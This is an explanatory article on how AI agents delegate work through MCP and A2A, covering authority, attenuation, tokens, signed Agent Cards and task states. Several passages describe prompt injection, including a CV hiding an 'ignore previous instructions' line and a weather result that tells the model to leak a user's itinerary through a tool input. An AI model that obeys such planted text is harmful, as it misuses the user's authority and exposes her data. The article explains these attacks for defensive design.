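# How AI agents delegate work to other agents: autonomy, trust boundaries and control in multi-agent protocols

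## Agents, tools and what delegation transfers

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools. A tool, such as a calculator, a database query or a function that sends an email, is a function or data source that the agent calls with stated inputs to get a result. Agents also increasingly hand work to one another. The calling agent hands over a task, and the receiving agent accepts it and works on it. The two may belong to different companies. Two open standards have become prominent: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and give it tasks.

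An agent, unlike a tool, chooses its own next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reserves the word "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. It uses "workflow" for systems in which models and tools follow code paths that a programmer set in advance. For example, a program that uses a model to read a customer's email, then always looks up the order and drafts a reply, is a workflow because the model doesn't choose the steps.

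The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* lists further differences between tools and agents. Tools have structured inputs and outputs and behave predictably, while agents keep track of long exchanges and may do things their callers did not foresee. These are tendencies more than tests, because a search over thousands of airfares can also return results its caller did not expect and still be a tool.

### One trip, booked two ways

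Suppose a woman has to be in Lisbon by nine on a Tuesday morning and asks her assistant, an agent, to arrange the trip. The assistant could do this with tools. It calls a flight search with two cities and a date, chooses a Monday evening flight from the results, and calls a booking function with the flight number, her name and the fare. The assistant makes every choice itself, and the booking function returns only a booking reference or an error.

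It could also hand the trip to a travel agency's agent, with a request such as "Lisbon by nine on Tuesday, hotel near the venue, under 400 euros". The agency's agent then decides whether she flies the night before, which airline to try first, whether a cheaper hotel justifies a longer walk, and whether to come back with a question. It may call its own booking functions or pass the hotel booking to another agent.

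A developer can blur the distinction between agents and tools by putting the agency's agent behind a single function, such as one that takes a travel request and returns an itinerary. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes a system built this way, in which each agent sits behind an MCP server that offers exactly one tool. The tool for the "solution agent" calls a language model, which has further tools for writing source code. The study concludes that the outermost tool becomes "nearly equivalent to the agent". In the other direction, Jones and Blount (2026) suggest in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* that an agent's skill could appear as an MCP tool if calling it is simple enough.

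Jones and Blount conclude that the boundary between agents and tools depends on the interaction, not the code behind the endpoint. That rule is sensible for choosing a protocol but probably wrong for questions of control. An agent behind a function can still pick a bad hotel or spend too much, and a caller who thinks of it as a tool is less likely to expect that.

### What passes with the task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a job means assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting the job into parts, so it also involves accountability for the outcome. In the Lisbon case, the assistant might transfer the work, the decisions, the authority to act and the responsibility for the outcome, or only some of these.

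They are easily separated. The assistant can leave all the searching to the agency's agent but keep the decision, by asking for ten itineraries and picking one. It can also let the agency's agent choose the itinerary without giving it the means to pay. The airline's booking function can charge a card but makes no choices. If the agency's agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, the woman may well bear the loss, though she made none of the choices that led to it.

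*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same separation from a security perspective. The user who asked for a task, the program that chose an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may be four separate entities. A valid credential therefore does not establish that the right person authorised this particular action for this purpose.

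An instruction in ordinary language can leave the limits of an agent's authority unstated. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) list what "Handle my travel" leaves open, including the spending ceiling, the acceptable airports, whether non-refundable purchases are allowed, and who may see identity documents. A human secretary would know these details from years of acquaintance, or ask. Zhu and Cai propose a separate software layer that turns the instruction into limits a machine can enforce, with named resources, permitted operations, caps on value and time, and a list of actions that need approval. They also distinguish lasting authority from lasting memory. It is convenient if an agent remembers a traveller's seat preference next year, but if it can still charge her card, somebody has to manage that risk.

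Authority can pass in several forms. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation between agents on the human and legal kind, distinguishes among others:

- full delegation, where the agent acts for the delegator without constraints;
- scoped delegation, which covers only some of the delegator's actions or resources (flights but not hotels);
- conditional delegation, which holds only in stated circumstances (only while the fare stays under 400 euros);
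- group delegation, which needs several parties to approve.

None of these settles the legal position. Agents that use A2A rely on established security mechanisms and their deployers' policies. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the participants need additional arrangements before the authority between them has legal meaning. If an agent books the wrong Tuesday, the booking can pass every technical check and still leave the agency and the woman in dispute over who pays for the mistake.

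### Four questions

Handovers between programs differ in who decides the next step, what the caller can see, where the check on authority takes place, and how the caller waits for the result. The three versions of the Lisbon trip would typically compare like this:

| | Flight booked by tool call | Trip handed to the agency's agent | Agency's agent behind one function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next step? | The assistant | The agency's agent | The agency's agent |
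| What can the caller see? | The inputs and the result | Progress, questions and the itinerary | The request and the itinerary |
| Where does the check on authority take place? | At the airline's booking service | At the agency's server, then at each airline or hotel | At the agency's server, then at each airline or hotel |
| How does the caller wait? | For a few seconds, until the reply | For minutes or hours, with updates | Often with the call open until the agent finishes |

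In the last column, the receiving agent controls the steps, as in full delegation, but the caller sees about as much of the work as it would with a simple function.

Even the middle column gives the caller a narrow view. A2A assumes an opaque agent, whose model, plan, memory and tools are hidden from the caller. Ghumare (2026) writes in *A2A v1.0* that the caller gets only a public description of the agent, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through. Companies have good reason to want this opacity, since it lets them work together without showing each other how their systems run. But Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that it also makes it harder to find faults, verify results and determine who is liable.

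### The vocabulary of checking

Authentication means checking who is making a request, as when the agency's server confirms that a message comes from the woman's assistant. Authorization means deciding what the requester may do. Once the server has identified the assistant, it must then check whether the assistant is allowed to spend 400 euros of her money. A token is a digital credential that a program presents with a request to show identity or permission, such as one from her bank that allows a single payment of up to 400 euros.

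Authentication is mostly easy for people and ordinary programs, but it is less settled for agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the American standards institute NIST, lists basic questions that are still open, including what strong authentication of an agent would consist of and whether an agent's identity should last or end with the task.

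A trust boundary is a point where data or instructions pass between parties that should not accept each other's claims without checking. The assistant is at one when the agency's agent replies that the hotel needs a scan of her passport.

Attenuation is the rule that each handover may narrow the authority passed on but never widen it: out of a 400-euro travel budget, the agency's agent may give a hotel agent leave to spend 150 euros, and never 500. *DelegateGuard* (2026) makes the rule exact. A child grant $G_c$ may come from a parent grant $G_p$ only if its purpose is no broader, if its data labels, operations and destinations are each a subset of the parent's, as in

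$$\text{operations}(G_c) \subseteq \text{operations}(G_p),$$

and if it allows fewer further handovers. In the paper's example, an agent holds the right to summarise confidential contracts and to send results to the user or to internal systems. It may start a formatting agent that can only transform text and send it to the user. If the request for that second grant adds an outside web address as a destination, the system refuses it before the formatting agent receives anything.

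If each agent passes on only a subset of the permissions it holds, no grant further down the chain can exceed the first one. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, provided that an enforcement point verifies the credential at every step. This condition matters in practice. *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes that widely used token standards can record who acted for whom along a chain, but that this record does not narrow the permissions being passed on.

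Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, describes a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The trick can work because a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data; it receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

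A confused deputy is a program whose legitimate authority can be misused by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the example that gave the problem its name, which predates the web. Customers of the computing company Tymshare could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

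The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not indicate which one it was using. To fix this, Hardy proposed capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

An agent is in a similar position to the compiler, but a worse one. It acts on authority from its user, and often from the company that runs it, while reading web pages, emails and other agents' messages written by people with no authority. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should focus on ordinary software that limits what a misled model can do. Attenuation, one such limit, does not stop the agency's agent from following a hidden instruction on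 a hotel's page, but it restricts what the hotel's owner could gain.

### Waiting for the answer

In a synchronous call, the caller waits for the final answer before going on. An asynchronous task continues after the request returns, and the caller collects the result later. The assistant would look up a fare synchronously, but it would do better to delegate a whole trip to the agency's agent as an asynchronous task and work on something else in the meantime.

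Whether a caller should wait on an open call or use an asynchronous task depends on how long the work takes, not directly on whether a tool or an agent does it. A tool may be slow if it has to process a year of sales records, while an agent may answer a single question quickly. According to Ghumare, waiting on an open call is fine for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, because network equipment between the two ends is likely to drop the connection before the job finishes. With an asynchronous task, the caller can track progress by asking repeatedly, holding a connection open for updates, or giving the receiving agent an address to send them to.

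Longer waits also make it more likely that a permission that was right when the woman gave it will be wrong by the time the agency's agent acts on it. In the meantime, fares can rise, tokens can expire, and she may decide not to go to Lisbon. A check made only at the start will miss these changes.

### The Contract Net Protocol

Programs were delegating tasks to each other long before language models. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) designed a way for a network of processors to divide up a problem that none of them could solve alone, and tested it in a simulation of sensors that map vehicle traffic. A processor with a task to delegate acts as manager and announces the task. Processors that could do it send bids, and the manager awards the contract to one or more of them. These contractors do the work, while the manager monitors it and handles the results.

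In Smith's worked example, node 25 has computing power but no sensors. Its announcement briefly describes the task and gives the conditions for bidding (the bidder must have a sensor and be in the right area), the information a bid should include, and a deadline. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them. The choice is mutual, since each sensor node has already ranked the managers by distance and bid to the nearest. A contractor may split its task and become the manager of the pieces. It sends interim and final reports, and if the manager ends the contract, the contractor stops its subcontracts too.

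Neither MCP nor A2A has bidding in its core. A2A most resembles Smith's directed contract, a shortcut in which a manager that already knows the right node awards it the task without an announcement or bids, and the node may refuse. An A2A task likewise goes to one chosen agent, which can reject it, report progress and return results. An MCP tool call is closer to Smith's plain request for information, which the receiving node answers without deciding whether to accept the job. Developers can still build something like bidding on top. Jones and Blount imagine a restaurant's agent that uses A2A to get prices and delivery times from several suppliers' agents before it picks one.

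The larger difference is that Smith's nodes could take more for granted, because they were parts of a single cooperative system. His messages carry a sender and a time but no credential, and the protocol doesn't check whether node 42 has the sensors it lists. When agents belong to different companies, somebody has to check such claims, and today's protocols do this only partly. Zhu and Cai point out that a signature can protect an agent's description of itself from tampering but is not evidence that the agent can do the work.

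## A tool call through the Model Context Protocol

The evening before her flight, the woman asks her assistant what the weather is like in Lisbon. The assistant's model has no live data, so it has to call a tool. Suppose the tool is a weather lookup that another company offers through MCP, using the version released on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The application the woman uses is the host. It runs the conversation, connects to the model and handles her consent. For each server it connects to, the host creates one client, a component that exchanges messages only with that server. The server offers the tools and may run on her laptop or at another company. The host, its model and its clients make up the calling agent.

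The design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* state that a server should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The weather company learns that somebody asked about Lisbon, but not why she is going or which airline's server the assistant consulted a minute earlier.

### Finding the tool

The client first sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, a machine-readable definition of the inputs the tool takes. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `get_weather`, whose one required input is `location`, a city name or zip code supplied as text. A tool may also have an output schema, with fields such as temperature, conditions and humidity, and the server must then return results in that form.

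The host passes these descriptions to the model, which has little other information to use when it chooses a tool. The client can keep the list for as long as the server's reply allows, which is five minutes in the example. The list may differ between callers, because a server can leave out tools that the caller's token does not cover.

### What the request carries

Once the model has chosen `get_weather`, the client sends a single request with everything the server needs:

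| Part of the request | In the weather call | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 2 | Yes |
| Method | `tools/call` | Yes |
| Tool and inputs | `get_weather`, with `location` set to "Lisbon" | Yes |
| Protocol version | 2026-07-28 | Yes |
| Client capabilities | Can show the user a form | Yes |
| Client name and version | "travel-assistant", 1.0 | No |
| Access token | A credential for this weather server | Only if the server demands one |

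In earlier versions, a connection began with a handshake in which client and server exchanged versions and capabilities. The server could then issue a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. The Model Context Protocol project explained in its May 2026 release-candidate post that this tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the identifier. A busy service runs many copies, so its operators had to route each client back to the right one or give all the copies a shared store of sessions. The July version drops the handshake and the session, so any copy can answer any request.

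The code examples in the May and July posts omit the version and the capabilities from the request body, probably for readability. But the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of the base protocol requires a server to reject a request without those fields, so a developer who copied either example would get an error. The client's name, which the examples do include, is optional. The client supplies it and nobody verifies it, so servers should not use it for security decisions.

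Over the web, the request also repeats the method and the tool's name in its headers, the short labels that come before the body. A company can therefore block a particular tool at its network gateway without reading the rest of the message.

Some tasks still need information to be kept between calls. For instance, a shop's server can offer a tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model then includes when it adds an item. The specification calls this kind of handle "a name, not a capability". Unlike the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the compiler, the handle identifies the basket without granting the right to use it, so the server should check the caller's permission on every call. On a server without a login, anyone who has the handle can use the basket, so the handle should be hard to guess and should expire.

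### Who decides, and how the caller waits

The caller's model picks the tool and the inputs, the server runs the lookup, and the model interprets the result. For example, the server might return "18°C, partly cloudy", and the assistant would then decide whether that calls for a coat.

After the model chooses a tool, the host can ask a person to approve the call before sending the request. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the host show the user the inputs before sending them. If a host asked for approval before every weather lookup, users would probably start clicking "yes" without reading.

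The model also decides what to do about most failures. If the assistant searches for flights on a date that has passed, the server can return an error explaining that the departure date must be in the future. The client should give this message to the model, which can correct the date and try again. The model is less likely to recover from an error in the structure of the request, such as naming a tool that doesn't exist.

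The caller waits for the answer and may receive progress notices. If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the answer is lost. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the client must then send the call again as a new request. Repeating a weather lookup is harmless, but repeating a purchase could leave the woman with two tickets unless the airline's server detects the duplicate. MCP has a separate Tasks extension for work that takes too long for an open call.

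### "Delete 3 files?"

Sometimes a server cannot finish a call without something from the user. The release-candidate post gives the example of a server that wants confirmation before it deletes three files. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the exchange would run like this:

1. The client calls the file tool, and the server works out that the operation would delete three files.
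2. The server ends the call with an interim result of the type `input_required`. This contains the question "Delete 3 files?" and a string called `requestState`, which holds whatever the server needs to resume the work.
3. The host shows the user the question and which server is asking, and she answers.
4. The client sends the original call again under a new identifier, with her answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
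5. The server checks the state, deletes the files and returns the final result.

No connection stays open while the user thinks, and a different copy of the server can handle the second call because the request contains everything it needs. The server cannot assume that the client will make that second call. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that an overloaded server can also return the state without a question, leaving the client to hold the unfinished work and send it back later.

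A server may ask the user a question only while it is serving a client's request. Earlier versions recommended this and the new one requires it, so that a prompt never reaches the user out of nowhere. In the final text, the server must put its question in a reply, because the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) of message patterns forbids servers to initiate requests. Every question therefore traces back to something the user or her agent started, although she may not recognise it if the agent chose the file server on its own.

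The format changed between May and July. The release-candidate post uses the label `inputRequired` for the interim result and a bare true-or-false value for the answer. The final specification uses `input_required` and requires forms to have named fields, so the same question needs a field such as `confirm` to hold the answer. A client that follows the final specification must treat the old label as invalid.

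More seriously, the example's `requestState` is unprotected. It is encoded in base64, which anyone can decode, and contains a step number and a list of three files, a, b and c. If a server checked on the first call that the user may delete those files, then on the second call deleted whatever was on the list, a malicious client could swap in files the user has no right to delete. The final specification requires servers to treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it. If the state affects permissions, access to data or the program's business logic, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any altered copy. A server that used the post's list for real deletions would break this rule.

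The server should also put the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request inside the protected state, so nobody can reuse it for another user or call. The same client can still send the approved state twice before it expires. If an operation must happen only once, the server has to keep its own record.

The user can accept, decline or dismiss a question. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a server must not use a form to ask for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials. It has to send the user to a web page instead, and the client learns only that the user agreed to open it. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the July release post that Supabase's tools would be able to ask users to confirm a query that would delete data or the cost of a new project.

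These confirmations protect the user from actions the model takes too quickly, but a dishonest client can still send the server a false answer. The user's answer to a form reaches the server through the client, and nothing in the message proves that a person gave it.

### Borrowing the caller's model

A server can also use the interim result to request a response from the caller's model, which MCP calls sampling. This lets a server offer a tool that summarises documents, for example, without having its own language model or an account with a model provider. The server sends a prompt to the client, the host runs the prompt through its model, and the client repeats the call with the model's answer attached.

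The host keeps a good deal of control over this. The Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) lets the server rate the importance of cost, speed and intelligence, each from 0 to 1, and suggest models by name, but the client chooses the model. The client may also change or ignore the server's general instructions to the model without telling the server. The user should be able to edit the prompt before it goes to the model and review the answer before it goes to the server.

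Sampling makes it less clear who decides the next step. The server writes the prompt and can include tools with it. The caller's model picks which tools to use, and the server runs them and sends the results back for another round. The caller presumably pays for the model's use.

The July version deprecates sampling, so it remains in the specification but new software should not adopt it. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that sampling was hard to implement properly, that few clients had supported it since its introduction in November 2024, and that servers could call a model provider directly. He also called it the most security-sensitive of the three features he proposed to deprecate, because servers can use it for prompt injection and data extraction. No version released before 28 July 2027 can remove sampling, according to the Model Context Protocol's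 *Deprecated Features* (2026).

Both posts assured developers that sampling would keep working in the meantime. The feature does still work, but some existing code breaks because the same release removed the channel that servers had used for sampling requests. The Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* guide for TypeScript programmers warns that the old function fails on connections that use the new version, where servers must instead put the sampling request inside an interim result.

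Van Gent expects the change to improve security, and it probably does for the host. But a server that calls a model provider directly chooses its own model and writes its own prompts, and neither is visible to the host.

### Tokens that work at one server

Authorization is optional in MCP, and a public weather service may not need it. The protocol's authorization rules apply to servers on the web, while a server on the woman's laptop takes its credentials from its local environment.

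Suppose the assistant now needs to read her itinerary from a file-storage service. It can start by sending a request with no token, as a walk-through from the Agentic AI Foundation describes. The service refuses the request and points the client to a document that names the authorization server, which issues tokens for the service. The woman logs in to that server through her browser and approves the access, and the client receives a token.

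The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the server a token is for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server. Otherwise, a dishonest weather service that received a token from the assistant might use it to open her files. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the client's token. If the file service needs data from a third company, it must get a separate token.

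The client sends the token with every request, and the server checks it each time. An expired token fails on the next call, even in the middle of a job. If the token is valid but too narrow, the server can reply with the scopes the operation needs, for example `files:write` as well as `files:read`. The client can then request a broader token from the authorization server, normally with the woman's approval. This doesn't breach the attenuation rule, because the additional authority comes from her and not from the agent that needs it.

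In Dynamic Client Registration, a client registers itself with each authorization server. The May post still described this as a current method and tightened its rules, but the final July specification deprecates it in favor of having each client publish a description of itself at a web address, where authorization servers can read it.

### Text from outside

Tokens protect the server from callers without permission, but the server's tool descriptions and results go straight into the input of the caller's model and can carry a prompt injection. The specification requires clients to treat a server's labels for its own tools, such as a claim that a tool only reads data, as untrusted unless they trust the server. It also recommends that clients check results before passing them to the model.

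The separation between servers is also weaker than it looks, because one model reads the output of all of them. A weather report could contain an instruction to fetch the woman's itinerary and put it in the `location` field of the next weather call. If the model followed it, her itinerary would reach the weather company even though neither server had access to the other and every token was valid. She could stop this if she were shown the inputs before each call and read them.

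### When the caller works for another agent

So far the woman has been using the host herself. Suppose her assistant has delegated the trip to the travel agency's agent, which books a room through a hotel's MCP server. The hotel's server receives the name of the tool, the inputs and the agency's token. MCP has no standard field for the woman, her assistant, her 400-euro budget or the purpose of the booking. If the agency's token covers any room at any price, the server will accept a booking for a 900-euro suite because it can't check the price against her budget.

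Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined the July authorization rules, assuming that an attacker fully controls what the agent's model writes. They credit MCP with using short-lived tokens, restricting each token to one server, and running checks outside the client's model. But they find nothing that narrows authority at each handover, and no record of who delegated to whom across a chain of agents. Their findings call for some caution because they read the specification but did not attack a running system, they work for a company that sells a product in this area, and two of their tables grade MCP differently on revocation and audit. The gap is visible in the specification's own list of standard request fields, which has no field for a delegator or for limits on the delegated authority.

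Two optional features come close. A request can carry a trace identifier, which lets engineers connect the hotel booking to the assistant's original request in their logs, but it doesn't prove that anybody gave permission. Companies can also add their own fields, such as a spending limit, but these have no effect if the hotel's server isn't programmed to handle them.

Mid-call questions have the same problem. If the hotel's server asks for confirmation of a non-refundable rate, the question goes to the agency's client. The agency's agent might pass it back to the woman's assistant by some other route, or answer it itself. If no person is available, the client can leave forms out of its declared capabilities, and the hotel's server then must not send one. If the server asks and receives an "accept", it must tie the answer to the user identity behind the request. That identity may well be the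 agency's account, and the woman may never have seen the question.

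## A task handed to an outside agent through Agent2Agent

A planning agent needs a driving route from Mountain View, California, to San Francisco International Airport that avoids toll roads, but it has no maps or traffic data. It uses A2A to give the job to a route-planning agent run by another company, one that the planning agent's developers have never dealt with. Ghumare uses this example to explain version 1.0 of the protocol. The A2A specification includes a sample description of a suitable agent, the "GeoSpatial Route Planner Agent" of a fictional company, Example Geo Services.

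Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it in June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Version 1.0, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes as the first stable version, came out in March 2026. By April, A2A had more than 150 supporting organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). In August 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, accepted A2A as a project, according to the A2A Project's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The format changed a good deal over this period, and Ghumare warns that almost everything in the guides from 2025, including his own, is now wrong about field names and structure.

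### Reading the Agent Card

The planner starts by fetching the vendor's Agent Card, the file that lists an A2A agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The card is normally at a fixed path on the vendor's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, and anyone can read it without logging in.

The planner still has to know which website to look at. Jones and Blount note that A2A doesn't prescribe a global registry of agents, so a company can use a public catalogue, keep its own list, or give its agent the addresses directly. In practice, somebody has usually narrowed down the vendors before the protocol is used.

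The main fields of the sample card would serve the planner as follows:

| Field | In the route planner's card | Use to the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Name, description and provider | Route planning by Example Geo Services | Learn who claims to run the agent |
| Skills | Routes that take account of traffic, and personalised maps | Decide whether to send the job here |
| Supported interfaces | Three addresses, in order of preference | Pick one it can use |
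| Capabilities | Live updates, notifications, and a fuller card after login | Know which optional features will work |
| Input and output formats | Text or structured data in; structured data, map data or a web page out | Prepare the request and read the result |
| Security schemes | Login with a Google account | Get the right credential |
| Signatures | One | Check where the card came from |

A skill is defined much more loosely than an MCP tool. It has a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few example requests, but no schema defining the exact inputs. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, describes skills as "largely a descriptive concept" and as behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare compares the examples to product copy, because a calling agent may read them when it chooses where to send work.

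Jones and Blount call the card "a contract for starting an interaction". That describes its technical role well, but the standard card has no field that commits the vendor to a price, deadline or route quality.

### What a signature proves

A vendor can sign its card. To do so, the vendor puts every field except the signature in a standard order, removes unnecessary spaces, and signs the resulting text with a private key that only the vendor should hold. The planner rebuilds the text in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has changed the card, for example to send route requests to a different server, the check fails.

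A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact card. The planner also needs to know whose key it is. The signature can include an address where clients can download the public key, but an impostor could write a card in the vendor's name, sign it with their own key, and give the address of that key, and the signature would still be valid. To avoid this, the planner needs a list of keys from providers it already trusts, or some other way to connect the key with the company. In the sample card, the key is on the same domain as the agent, while the provider's website is on another. These are placeholder addresses, but a real client would have to check whether both domains belong to the same company.

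If the planner fetches the card directly from the vendor's website over an encrypted connection, the website's certificate already provides similar evidence of where the card came from. A signature is probably more useful when the card comes from a catalogue or a stored copy, since somebody else could have altered it.

Zhu and Cai warn that a signature is not evidence of ability. Example Geo Services could promise routes based on real-time traffic, use last year's averages instead, and still have a valid signature. A signature also doesn't give the vendor permission to receive the job. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, points out that operators still have to choose which cards to trust and restrict which outside agents their own agents can reach.

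Signing a card is optional. The specification recommends that clients verify at least one signature before they trust a card, but a client can accept an unsigned one.

### Choosing an interface and logging in

The sample card offers the same service at three addresses, one each for JSON-RPC, gRPC, and ordinary web requests containing JSON, a text format for structured data. These are common ways for programs to send requests to each other. The planner uses the first listed method it supports. If it supports none of them, it can't delegate the job to this vendor.

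The planner also sends its A2A version with every request. Ghumare notes that a server must treat a missing version as 0.3, so a planner that leaves it out may get an error from a server that supports only 1.0.

Next, the planner needs a credential. The sample card requires a Google login through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people use an account from one company to identify themselves to another. The planner learns through A2A what kind of credential it needs, but has to get it through other systems. If the vendor required its own access key instead, a person might have to open an account and accept the terms of service before the planner could delegate the task.

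The vendor's server must check the credential on every request and then apply its own rules about what the caller may do. The sample card requires only an account identifier, a profile and an email address. These help the vendor identify the account holder, but they don't include a spending limit or permission to plan routes.

These checks mainly protect the vendor. They don't establish whether the traveller allowed the planner to give her home address to Example Geo Services. The planner's own software has to check that before it sends the message.

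### Sending the request

The planner can now send its request in ordinary language: "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls". The message has an identifier and one or more parts, which can contain text, a file, a link or structured data. The planner can also list the formats it accepts for the result.

Every message from the caller has the role "user", even when another agent wrote it, so the vendor's agent can't tell from the role whether a person asked for the route or a program came up with the request.

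By default, the request stays open until the task ends or the vendor's agent needs something from the caller, which suits a quick job like this one.

According to the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, the receiving agent chooses whether to reply with a single message, which ends the interaction, or create a task and report on its progress. With a single message, the planner has no task to track or cancel. *A2A protocol*, a guide on Google's developer forum, recommends messages for exchanges such as finding out what an agent can do.

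Ghumare advises developers to treat a direct message as a complete answer with no task behind it. That is correct at the software level, but the message may still contain a question, because the specification allows an agent to ask for clarification before it creates a task. An answer such as "Take Highway 101 north" and a question such as "Which terminal?" could therefore arrive in the same form, and the planner's model would have to read the text to tell them apart.

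The specification recommends returning results in a task with an artifact, which is an output such as a document, an image or a set of data. Its simplest example returns even a one-line weather forecast as a completed task with an artifact named "Weather Report". The weather tool in the MCP example would have returned the same information as the result of a call, with no task to track.

### Following the task and collecting the route

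If the vendor's agent creates a task, it gives the task an identifier, and the planner uses this to ask about progress or send more information. Google Cloud lists nine possible states. For the route, they would mean the following:

| State | Meaning | Who acts next |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The vendor's agent has acknowledged the task | The vendor's agent |
| Working | The vendor's agent is planning the route | The vendor's agent |
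| Input required | The vendor's agent needs more information | The planner or the traveller |
| Authorization required | The vendor's agent needs a credential or an approval | The planner, or someone it contacts |
| Completed | The vendor's agent reports success | The planner, which collects and checks the route |
| Failed | The task ended with an error | The planner, which can try again with a new task |
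| Canceled | The task stopped before it was complete | The planner, if it still needs a route |
| Rejected | The vendor's agent has decided not to do the job | The planner, which can change the request or try another vendor |
| Unspecified | The state is unknown | The planner, which should ask again |

A task normally moves from submitted to working to completed, and the artifact arrives before or with the completed status. The route could have one part with the directions and distances as structured data, and another with a link to a map. The planner should check any link before opening it, because a dishonest vendor could supply an address inside the planner's company network and cause the planner to send a request there.

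"Completed" is the vendor's judgement. A task can be complete in this sense although the route leads to the wrong airport.

Completed, failed, canceled and rejected tasks accept no further messages. If the traveller later decides to stop for lunch too, the planner has to start a new task. It can link the new task to the old one by reusing its context identifier, which groups related tasks and messages. The specification recommends that agents use this shared context, but it doesn't guarantee that the vendor's agent will remember the first route.

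The planner can also ask to cancel a task in progress. The request may fail, for instance because the vendor's agent has already finished or can't stop at that stage.

### Refusing the job or asking a question

Tools can fail, and a server can refuse a tool call if the caller lacks permission. A2A's rejected state also covers the receiving agent deciding that it "can't or won't proceed", in Google Cloud's words. The agent can reject a task when it arrives or after looking into it.

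Suppose the planner asks for a route for a lorry 4.5 metres high. After some work, the vendor's agent finds that its maps don't include bridge heights. It can reject the task rather than risk sending the lorry under a low bridge. A simple routing function with no input for height could not have accounted for this problem unless its programmer had anticipated it.

The vendor's agent doesn't have to give a reason, because the message that accompanies a status is optional. Without a reason, the planner can't tell whether to rephrase the request, wait, or try another agent.

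The vendor's agent can also exert influence by requesting input. Suppose an accident has closed part of the freeway, and the toll-free route will now take forty minutes longer than the toll route. The vendor's agent can pause the task and ask whether the traveller would rather save time or money. The planner sends its answer with the same task identifier, and the work continues.

The planner might already have the flight's departure time and answer the question itself, or it might ask the traveller. A2A leaves this choice to the planner. MCP's questions, by contrast, are meant for the user.

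The vendor's agent also chooses which options to present. If it offers a toll road and a two-hour detour, the planner will probably accept the toll road, even if there is a reasonable third route. The agent may also ask for information it doesn't need, such as the traveller's name, and the planner has to decide whether to provide it. The planner sets the goal and answers the questions, but the vendor's agent decides on the steps and has a lot of influence over which decisions come back to the planner.

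### What the planner cannot see

Because the vendor's agent is opaque, the planner can't see where the traffic data comes from, how the agent weighed time against distance, or whether it delegated part of the job. In Ghumare's version of the example, the vendor's call to its own tools is the only step that A2A doesn't describe.

The designers intended this opacity and listed "opaque execution" among the specification's guiding principles. It protects the vendor's routing methods and, perhaps just as importantly, lets the vendor change its model or map supplier without requiring every caller to change its software. It also lets the planner request a route without revealing the rest of the traveller's plans.

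Someone who calls a tool, such as an MCP weather tool, doesn't normally see its code either. But a tool usually has a narrower job than an agent, so the caller has less to check.

How much the vendor's opacity matters depends on what the planner wants to verify. The planner can use an ordinary map to check that the route begins in Mountain View, ends at the airport and avoids toll roads. To check that the route is the fastest in current traffic, it would need its own traffic data and routing software, and with those it would have little need for the vendor. The route also doesn't show whether the vendor kept the traveller's home address or sent it to another company. For that, the planner's operator has to rely on a contract, an audit or the vendor's reputation.

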